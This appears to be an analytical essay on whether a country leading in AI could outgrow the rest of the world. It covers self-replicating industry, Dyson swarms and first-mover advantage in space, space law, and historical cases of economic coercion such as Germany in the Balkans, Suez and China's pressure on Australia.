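More energy raises output only if people can use it. They can't use much of the Sun's extra energy on Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Using an amount equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight the planet absorbs, about 60 times today's consumption, would warm Earth roughly as much as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far. Most of the work that uses this energy would therefore have to take place in space. Computing is the obvious candidate, because data centres can send their results to Earth by radio. Minerals are harder to sell. According to Brookings Register's *Capitalism and the cosmos* (2025), nobody has a viable business model for bringing space resources back to Earth.

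### How fast machines could multiply

A country could build industry on this scale only with machines that make more machines. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three phases. In the first, they think AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. Robots then replace the workers, and the stock of robots and factories doubles about once a year. In the last phase, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls this atomically precise manufacturing.

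The yearly figure has the best support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from US government tables showing what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and what equipment and buildings each had. He replaces the workers with robots and chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. Output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that a tenfold rise in their cost makes little difference. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

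These estimates describe an economy that has already automated. Binder expects the transition to be slower, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and then two more years to double again. The estimates use real production data, but their assumption that machines could do every job in those 402 industries is conjecture.

Binder's calculation also leaves out research, so a larger country would not grow faster, just as in Erdil and Besiroglu's economy without technological progress. The advantage would go to the country that starts first, and he estimates that a two-year head start would lead to a fourfold difference in production.

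Doubling times of weeks are much more speculative. Davidson and Hadshar infer them from how costs have fallen as industries gained experience and from how fast living things reproduce. Some bacteria double in about 20 minutes, so very fast copying is physically possible, but bacteria don't have to make steel or computer chips, as industry does.

### A swarm around the Sun

The best-known plan for using most of the Sun's output is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate mirrors and solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate how quickly machines could build one by taking Mercury apart. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the energy collected goes into launching rock and metal into space, half of this material becomes collectors, and each batch takes five years to process and move into position.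 The new collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the digging. In their calculation, taking Mercury apart takes 31 years, and most of the material is removed in the last four.

To grow from one square kilometre to a complete sphere at Mercury's distance, the swarm has to double about 55 times, or once every seven months on average. Energy is hardly a constraint, because on these assumptions each square kilometre of collectors can launch the material for more than a hundred others every year. However, the model doesn't include the diggers, refineries and factories, which would have to multiply just as fast. If this equipment doubled once a year, as in Binder's estimate for Earth, the swarm would take about 55 years, or 110 if the equipment doubled every two years.

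Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a civilisation could start spreading to other galaxies fairly easily, which makes the absence of visible aliens more puzzling. A delay of a few centuries doesn't matter for that argument. They assume only that people could build self-copying machines "over the next few millennia". They cite a detailed 1980 design for a self-copying space probe that would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to make a copy, mainly because it would gather fuel so slowly.

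Rockets would probably not be the main obstacle. At the thickness the paper assumes, one square kilometre of reflectors weighs about 3,900 tonnes, and landing each tonne on Mercury with chemical rockets takes very roughly ten tonnes in low orbit. SpaceX made 89 Starlink flights in 2024, according to The Space Review, and at around 17 tonnes a flight they carried about 1,500 tonnes into low orbit. At that rate, launching the first square kilometre would take 26 years. But a builder could start with a hundredth of that area and let the array grow. This would cut the launch time to about three months and add only seven doublings, or four years at the paper's average pace.

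| Step | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's output is 2.2 billion times what Earth receives | Measurement and geometry | Established |
| Rockets deliver the first equipment | Existing rockets | Engineering estimate |
| Automated industry on Earth doubles every one to two years | Production data from 2017 | Estimate that assumes full automation |
| Machines copy themselves in space from local rock | Paper designs and analogy with living things | Conjecture |
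| A swarm is complete in 31 years | Energy calculation without the factories | Conjecture |
| Industry doubles in days or weeks | Biology and past cost trends | Conjecture |

*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that construction could start between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years. Its author, who favors mining asteroids, bases these estimates on an unpublished model and concedes that the post doesn't justify them well.

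### Does the first to arrive take everything?

Suppose that a country with a fraction $s$ of world output starts building in space, and the rest of the world follows after a lag $L$. Both sides send equipment in proportion to their output, and the equipment doubles every $D$ years until the resources run out. The leader's holdings divided by everyone else's are then

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\; 2^{L/D}$$

If there is no lag, a country with 60 per cent of output gets 60 per cent of the resources, as in the modest form of Davidson's argument. To take much more, it would need the lead given in the table.

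| Doubling time in space | Lead needed to take 90 per cent | Lead needed to take 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 months | 3.5 years |
| 1 year | 2.6 years | 6 years |
| 2 years | 5.2 years | 12 years |

A half-year lead, about the present gap in AI models, is too short in every row of the table. A 26-month lead, equal to China's gap in compute, would be long enough only in the first row. With yearly doubling, a country with 60 per cent of output and a 26-month lead would get 87 per cent of the resources.

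These leads matter only if industry grows faster in space than on Earth. If both doubled every year, the rest of the world could launch two years later with a first shipment four times as large, and the leader would have gained nothing by leaving early. In a comment on the forum post, Davidson asks whether space gives the first mover any advantage beyond ordinary compounding. He guesses that Earth has so much room for growth that the contest might be decided before anyone needed to expand into space.

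According to the post, catching up would be very expensive. In its example, a first mover spends $500 million, and a rival who starts four years later has to spend $40 billion to catch up. A large country could afford that, since investment in AI alone is close to $1 trillion a year. If costs kept growing at the same rate, a rival who started eight years later would have to spend $3.2 trillion.

A latecomer could catch up if its machines multiplied faster. If the leader's equipment doubled every 12 months and the rival's every 9, a rival that started four years late would catch up 16 years after the leader began. The leader's swarm would then have completed only 16 of its 55 doublings, and almost all the resources would still be unclaimed.

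Distance gives the first mover little protection. The simplest low-energy route to Mercury takes about three and a half months, although NASA's MESSENGER probe took six and a half years to enter orbit because it saved fuel by looping past other planets. Collectors already in place wouldn't secure the sunlight either, because a rival could build closer to the Sun and shade them. A full sphere at a third of Mercury's distance from the Sun has a ninth of the area, so it would need far less material. But an absorbing panel there would reach roughly 650°C, which few of today's electronics would survive. The post concludes that the builder with the most heat-resistant design might win, whether or not it came first.

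The first mover could also try to hide its project or stop others from reaching space. The post's author sees only a 20 per cent chance that someone could disguise a swarm as asteroid mining, and doesn't think the disguise would last long. The first mover could instead fill low orbits with debris. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* doubts that this would work, because rockets could carry shields, but doesn't rule out better ways to stop launches. Shooting down a rival's rockets would be coercion, so the country would no longer be outgrowing the rest peacefully.

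Satellites offer some evidence on a much smaller scale. According to Phenomenal World (2026), early American dominance gave American companies lasting advantages. But a RAND study summarised in New Space Economy's *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* (2023) found that the gain from innovating first in space can be short-lived, because adversaries adapt. Orbits and radio frequencies are easier to hold than sunlight, since governments already recognise one another's registrations.

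A country would find it even harder to monopolise other stars by leaving first. A ship travelling at 10 per cent of the speed of light would take about 44 years to reach Alpha Centauri. A ship travelling at 11 per cent could leave almost four years later and still arrive first.

A leader would also have little time to gain control of the solar system's resources by using them. If followers matched its technology within 11 years, as in the faster of the two cases above, a swarm growing at Armstrong and Sandberg's average pace would by then collect far less than a millionth of the Sun's light. To secure 90 per cent at its peak, the leader would have to claim resources it had not yet used, and other countries would have to accept that claim.

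### What the law allows

Current law gives no country such a claim. According to New Space Economy, 114 countries have ratified the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article I of the treaty guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Article II, as quoted in Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, prohibits "national appropriation" of outer space by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means.

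Governments disagree about whether this covers material that someone digs up. The Space Review lists the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan as countries with their own laws on space mining. Under the American law of 2015, citizens can own what they extract from an asteroid, but this does not give the United States a claim to the asteroid itself. The Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for space exploration, contain a similar principle. Brookings Register reports that Russia and China defend space as common property. However, the major space powers have stayed out of the 1979 Moon Agreement, which would have gone further in that direction.

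Supporters of the American position often compare mining to fishing, because fishermen own their catch without owning the sea. The comparison works while miners take small amounts, but a company that turned a whole asteroid into solar collectors would own all of its material, so the asteroid's legal status would no longer matter to anyone else.

The law on sunlight is even less clear. According to the forum post, building a Dyson swarm is legal today because probes already collect solar energy without objection. That is probably right for a small swarm, but one that left no light for other countries would be very hard to reconcile with their right to use space freely.

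The treaty has no court or police to enforce it, and a member can leave on one year's notice. A country with 90 per cent of world output could probably ignore it, but other countries might then refuse to recognise its claims, and it would have to defend them by force. Francois and Polanco (2026) warn in *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce* that early space companies may fight over resources as the first multinationals did. In their model, a government may strengthen its companies' ability to fight to get better terms in a treaty that bans fighting.

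Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes agreeing on limits before anyone can gain much by breaking them. The limits might take effect only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of Earth's. If the space economy then doubled every year while Earth's stood still, it would match Earth's in less than seven years, so countries would have to settle the details in advance. The rule they chose for dividing space could affect the outcome more than which country got there first. In the example with very large new resources, a leader with 4 per cent of the world's people would have about 4 per cent of output if countries divided space by population. If they auctioned it while the leader was producing 90 per cent of output, the leader could probably buy most of it.

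### Whether progress would end

Nobody knows whether useful discoveries will run out. Some technologies have clear limits. Commercial solar panels already turn at least a fifth of the light they receive into electricity, so a perfect panel would produce at most five times as much. Computing has far more room to improve, because today's chips use many thousands of times the energy that physics requires for each operation. New medicines, designs and films may have no limit, and they count towards output as long as people pay for them.

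The leader's advantage could shrink even if technological progress slowed without stopping. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that discovery would slow as fewer things remained to be found, even if technological maturity were far away. A two-year lead puts a country 69 per cent ahead if its technology improves by 30 per cent a year, but only 2 per cent ahead at 1 per cent a year.

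A leader could also try to preserve its position through ownership. Suppose the leader with 25 per cent of Earth's resources used its years at 90 per cent of output to buy a third of everyone else's resources. At maturity, if nearly all income went to the owners of resources, it would receive half of world income, although its share of output would still be 25 per cent. The income would last only as long as the leader kept the property, and Britain lost most of its foreign assets within about 40 years.

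MacAskill gives three reasons why property might last longer in future. AI systems could enforce a treaty or constitution indefinitely, with stored copies used to check that they had not drifted from their original purpose. Owners who did not age would not have to pass their wealth to heirs with other plans. And if planets or star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, even a weak owner could keep what it had. He admits that defenders' past advantages, such as castles and trenches, have always been temporary. The forum post's figure, that defending a star system would take only a fifth of the effort of attacking it, is a guess, because no one has any experience from which to estimate this.

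In national accounts, owning industry in space would be nearly the same as producing output there. Statisticians generally credit a ship's earnings on the high seas to the country where its operator is resident, and they would presumably treat a solar plant in orbit the same way. An American company that ran most of the industry in space could then give the United States a majority of world output, even if production on American soil did not increase. If the company moved to Luxembourg, Luxembourg could have the majority instead.

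## Whether economic size gives political control

Even if one country produced nearly everything, other governments would still have their own laws, borders and armies. Davidson and Sytsma disagree on whether that country's economic size would let it control those governments.

Forethought's essay treats outgrowing the rest of the world as a peaceful route to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, the ability to dominate the world completely. A country could have this advantage without ever using it, but it must be able to dominate even if others resist as strongly as they can. Davidson leaves aside whether other countries would go to war to stop the leader.

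Sytsma denies that economic dominance implies the power to compel others. In his view, institutions, deterrence and strategic choice determine whether economic dominance becomes political or military power, and his model includes none of these. He and Davidson consider leads of similar size, but neither explains how the leader would use its output to make other countries obey.

### How a large economy exerts pressure

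*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) defines power as the ability to make a foreign government or firm do something it would otherwise not want to do. The leader can demand only as much as the target would lose by refusing, a limit called the participation constraint. Suppose trade with the leader is worth 10 a year to a small country. The country will accept a demand that costs it 6 and refuse one that costs it 12. If another supplier could provide 7 of the 10, the leader can demand at most 3.

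The simplest threat is to withdraw aid, which works if the target can't find another donor. Refusing to buy a country's exports works if there are few other buyers. As Clayton and colleagues point out, sanctions on Russian oil and gas did less damage because China and India bought so much of both. Refusing to sell works if the target has no close substitute, as with the ASML machines that China needs to make advanced chips.

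Control of finance lets a government influence trade between other countries. The United States has pressed European banks to stop financing trade between Iran and other countries, although such trade can be legal in Europe. The banks comply because they would lose more from being shut out of the dollar system than from giving up this business. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that threats work best when combined, so that a target that defies the leading country in one area loses business in all of them. China's Belt and Road Initiative, for example, ties loans to trade. A borrower that defaults also risks its trade with China, so China can lend more than it otherwise could and ask for political favours in return.

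Influence over technical standards can spread to countries that the leading country cannot pressure directly. When the United States urged European companies to stop using network equipment from China's Huawei, each company that agreed made the equipment less attractive elsewhere, because such technology becomes more useful as more people use it.

A large economy can also build more weapons. The United States accounted for 37 per cent of world military spending in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. That is well above its share of world output. Converting factories to make weapons takes a few years. American industry built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944.

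### How dependence becomes leverage

Clayton and colleagues also derive what a small country loses if the leader cuts off its supplies. Let $\Omega$ be the fraction of the country's spending that goes to goods the leader controls, $\sigma$ the elasticity of substitution between goods, and $\beta$ a number between 0 and 1 for returns to scale. If $\sigma$ is above 1, their formula implies that consumption falls by the fraction

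$$1-(1-\Omega)^{\beta/(\sigma-1)}$$

The table sets $\beta$ at 1, which gives the largest losses.

| Spending on goods the leader controls (per cent) | Loss if $\sigma$ = 2 (per cent) | Loss if $\sigma$ = 3 (per cent) | Loss if $\sigma$ = 5 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 50 | 50 | 29 | 16 |
| 85 | 85 | 61 | 38 |
| 95 | 95 | 78 | 53 |
| 99 | 99 | 90 | 68 |

The target's dependence on the leader is what matters here, and it can differ greatly from the leader's share of world output. If a country makes half of what it uses, its losses stay within those in the second row even if the leader supplies everything else.

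The loss rises steeply as the leader approaches full control. With an elasticity of 3, reducing dependence from 95 to 85 per cent cuts the possible loss by 16 percentage points, compared with only 5 for a reduction from 20 to 10 per cent. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, conclude that countries could become much more secure by finding other suppliers for a few critical inputs. They estimate that almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing, while finance is an important source of American power because the United States and countries aligned with it often provide more than 80 or 90 per cent of a country's foreign-controlled financial services.

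### Germany and south-eastern Europe

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out much of this reasoning in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), in which he set out to explain how Germany had used trade against its weaker neighbours. He argued that either side can stop trading, so the side that would lose less has leverage over the other. In 1938 Germany bought 59 per cent of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria bought about 1 per cent of Germany's.

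Germany gained this position by offering good terms. The economist Jacob Viner reported that most Balkan countries were satisfied with their German trade deals for the first few years (Alacevich, *Economic Responses to Nazi Aggression in Europe*, 2024). Germany then bargained harder as it took more of their exports. By then the smaller countries would have found it hard to change course, because their farmers grew what Germany wanted and their exporters held credits they could spend only on German goods.

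Hirschman also devised a measure of this kind of dependence. In its modern form, if $s_i$ is the share of a country's trade with partner $i$, the index is

$$H=\sum_i s_i^2$$

On a scale of trade concentration, a country that trades equally with ten partners scores 0.1, and one that trades with a single partner scores 1. Bulgaria's sales to Germany alone gave it an export score of at least 0.35. Adam Smith expected free trade to run through so many small channels that losing one would hardly matter. Hirschman's figures showed that many countries' trade was far more concentrated than that.

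Later evidence suggests that Germany gained less from this trade than Hirschman thought. Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, examined German records of foreign exchange balances for 1938 to 1940 and found that trade policy alone had a small effect. Some of the region's dependence came from the collapse of its trade with the Soviet Union. Exploitation generally began with military occupation, and it was then massive.

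Foreign exchange balances can't show whether trade gave Germany political influence, but the events of 1941 suggest that trade alone was not enough to give it control. Bulgaria joined Germany's alliance that March, when German troops were already across the Danube in Romania. Yugoslavia, which also depended heavily on German trade, joined later that month. Two days later, officers overthrew its government, and Germany then invaded.

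### The United States and its neighbours

The United States produces about 88 per cent of the combined output of the three large North American countries at market exchange rates, and about 83 per cent at purchasing-power parity. It buys roughly three-quarters of Canada's goods exports and more than four-fifths of Mexico's. These sales equal nearly a fifth of Canada's output and more than a quarter of Mexico's, while American goods exports to each country equal little more than 1 per cent of American output. Neither neighbour has nuclear weapons or another customer of similar size nearby.

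Even so, Canada and Mexico have often refused to follow American foreign policy. Both kept diplomatic relations with Cuba throughout the Cold War, and neither joined the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Mexico, then a member of the United Nations Security Council, declined to support a resolution authorising the invasion.

President Trump put much more direct pressure on them in 2025, with tariffs that he justified by migration and the drug fentanyl.

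| American aim | Response by early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tighter border controls | Mexico sent 10,000 troops to the border; Canada funded a C$1.3 billion border plan |
| Action against drug gangs | Mexico handed over dozens of suspects; Canada appointed a fentanyl "czar" |
| No digital services tax | Canada dropped its tax |
| Less trade with China | Mexico raised tariffs on many Chinese goods to as much as 50 per cent; Canada agreed to admit 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff |
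| American troops against gangs in Mexico | Mexico refused |
| Canada as the 51st state | Canada refused |

The United States mostly obtained things that its neighbours could easily give or that their governments already partly wanted. It failed when it asked for control of territory. In January 2025 Trump said he would use "economic force" to annex Canada. The governing Liberals were then about 20 points behind in the polls, but they won the April election under Mark Carney, who campaigned on resisting Trump.

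The participation constraint helps to explain this. Suppose Canadians spend a fifth of their money on American goods and services. With an elasticity of substitution of 3, losing all those imports would cut Canadian consumption by about 11 per cent. A digital tax is worth far less than that to Canada, but most Canadians seem to value independence more than that. The calculation leaves out the factories that would close for lack of American customers, so the real loss would be larger, at least for some years.

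Carrying out the threat was also expensive for the United States, because American carmakers rely on parts that cross the border several times. Within days of the tariffs taking effect in March 2025, the US government exempted goods that met the rules of the North American trade agreement. Canada has since set out to double its exports to countries other than the United States within ten years, which would weaken future American threats if it succeeds.

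### Suez, Vietnam and the Soviet Union

After 1945 the United States had its largest share of world output and used it to shape international rules. It placed the dollar at the centre of the monetary system and has always held enough votes in the IMF to block the biggest decisions. Political scientists call this structural power, because the leader influences others by setting rules instead of issuing demands. The leader can also benefit from rules that limit its own actions. In a model by Clayton and colleagues, countries that expect coercion cut themselves off from the leader's financial system, which leaves all of them poorer than they would be without coercion. A leader that credibly limits its demands keeps them in the system, where it still has some power over them.

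Two uses of American economic pressure in 1956 had opposite results. In July the United States withdrew an offer to help Egypt pay for the Aswan High Dam. A week later Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, and the Soviet Union eventually financed the dam.

Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt that autumn, and investors began to sell the pound. Britain lost $279 million in November, about an eighth of its reserves. The United States would not support an IMF loan until Britain agreed to withdraw its troops, and they left by the end of December. France, which had arranged its own IMF credit before the attack, was more willing to continue.

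Egypt could turn to another donor, but Britain had no other source of enough dollars. Besides financial pressure, Britain faced opposition at home, condemnation at the United Nations and Soviet threats. It gave up a military operation, a much smaller concession than its independence.

In 1950 the Soviet Union had an economy about a third the size of the American one, yet it resisted American power for four decades. It tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and kept control of eastern Europe.

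Vietnam is an even clearer case of economic size failing to give political control. On Maddison's figures, the American economy in 1970 was about a hundred times as large as those of North and South Vietnam combined. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson offered a billion-dollar development programme for south-east Asia that North Vietnam could join once there was peace, and Hanoi rejected it. Years of bombing didn't make North Vietnam give up its aim of uniting the country, which it achieved in 1975, two years after American troops left. The Soviet Union and China supplied the North with weapons, and fear of a war with China kept the United States from invading it. An economy a hundred times as large was not enough to defeat a determined government with powerful allies. But the United States used only part of its strength, and a dominant country that no other could threaten would have less reason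 to hold back.

### China's pressure on Australia

Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 in April 2020. China, whose economy was about 11 times as large, responded over the following months with an 80 per cent tariff on Australian barley, tariffs of up to 218 per cent on wine, and unofficial bans on coal and other goods. Around 40 per cent of Australia's goods exports went to China at the time.

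Most of the affected exporters found other customers. Australia's Treasury estimated that sales of the targeted goods to China fell by A$5.4 billion in the year to June 2021, while sales of the same goods elsewhere rose by A$4.4 billion. The difference is about 0.05 per cent of Australian output. Coal and barley are easy to redirect, because buyers who lose their usual supplier to China will buy from Australia instead. Winemakers did much worse, since they had built a Chinese market for their own brands.

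China did not restrict imports of iron ore, Australia's most valuable export, because its steel mills could not replace the Australian supply. It lifted most of its restrictions on other Australian exports in 2023 and 2024, after a new Australian government had adopted a milder tone. Australia had not reversed its ban on Huawei equipment, and in 2021 it had agreed to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help.

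### Which limits would survive a 99 per cent share

Other suppliers and customers protected Egypt and Australia, but there would be few of them outside a leader with 99 per cent of world output. The leader would also lose very little by carrying out a threat to stop trading. If all other countries together produced 1 per cent of world output and spent a fifth of their income on the leader's goods, those sales would equal about 0.2 per cent of the leader's output.

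A threat to stop trading puts at risk only what the target gains from trade. A country that grows its own food, generates its own power and runs an open AI model on its own chips could refuse the leading country's demands and live about as well as it does now, even if people in the leading country were a hundred times richer. It would be much more exposed if its hospitals and power grid ran on the leading country's AI. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that AI companies could stage the equivalent of a national strike against a country by withholding critical applications.

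Coalitions would offer much less protection. Suppose the leader spends 3 per cent of its output on its armed forces and all other countries unite to match that spending.

| Leader's share of world output (per cent) | Share of their output the others must spend (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.5 |
| 80 | 12 |
| 90 | 27 |
| 99 | 297 |

The main powers in the Second World War spent around half of their output on the war at its peak. If the rest of the world united and spent the same share, it could match the military spending of a leading country with up to about 94 per cent of world output, but only for a few years and only if that country didn't increase its own spending.

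Other countries might not unite against the leader. After 1945 most rich countries allied themselves with the United States, the strongest economy, because they feared the Soviet Union more. The political scientist Stephen Walt argues that states join forces against the country that seems most threatening, which need not be the most powerful. A leader that grew without attacking anyone might therefore face no coalition until it was too large for a coalition to stop.

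Nuclear deterrence depends much less on economic size. North Korea produces less than a thousandth as much as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous. A very rich country might try to protect itself with missile defences. But if a rival fired 100 warheads and the defences had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, there would still be a 63 per cent chance that at least one got through. Reducing that to below 10 per cent would require about a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each warhead. A country with 99 per cent of world output might manage this, since 1 per cent of its output would nearly equal everything the others produced, but it could not test its defences against a real attack.

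Nuclear weapons protect a country's territory much better than its trade. Russia has thousands of warheads, but Western governments still froze the reserves it held in their countries after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A nuclear-armed country that had fallen behind could probably prevent the leading country from invading, but it could hardly force the leader to sell it AI.

Divisions within the leading country also limit its political control. American companies want foreign customers even when their government wants to cut those customers off, and Davidson expects many Americans to dislike making the whole world, including themselves, poorer in order to dominate other democracies. This limit would remain even if the country produced 99 per cent of world output, as long as its government did not control the companies. Carvalho describes a scenario in which the government does control them,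 because security worries turn the largest AI companies into partly public bodies within the security state.

Follower countries have a similar weakness. According to Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), a leading country can gain by pressuring foreign companies instead of their government, because each company pays less attention than the government does to how its compliance affects the rest of the country. For example, a government might refuse to close its domestic AI industry, while the country's banks and factories each agree to stop using domestic AI.

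### Where influence becomes coercion

If coercion means only force or the threat of force, none of the trade measures against Canada or Australia counts. Clayton and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include threats to withdraw trade or finance. They distinguish offering a benefit from threatening a punishment, but the difference depends on what the target could otherwise expect.

Suppose the leading country sells another country cheap AI for ten years, then makes renewal conditional on the buyer's vote at the United Nations. The leader can say that it never had a duty to sell. But a reasonable test is whether refusing would leave the buyer worse off than if it had never dealt with the leader. It could, if the buyer has lost the skills to do the work itself. The leader would then be exploiting a dependence that it helped to create, even if it never mentions force.

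Pressure on third countries is more serious because, if the leading country persuades them to stop supplying the target, it removes the alternative suppliers that limit its power. It can do this without force only while those countries prefer to comply. If some of them keep trading with the target, the leading country has to accept that trade or use force to stop their ships.

Complete world domination would also require obedience from countries willing to bear any economic loss, as North Vietnam was. The leading country would have to use force against such a country, threaten to use it, or give up. It could therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage peacefully through growth, but could not use that advantage against every country without coercion.

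A leader with 99 per cent of world output, and an army to match, might not have to make the threat explicit. A small neighbouring country would probably consider the leader's reaction before every important decision. Finland was in a similar position after losing two wars to the Soviet Union. In 1947 it turned down Marshall Plan aid because it feared how Moscow would respond.
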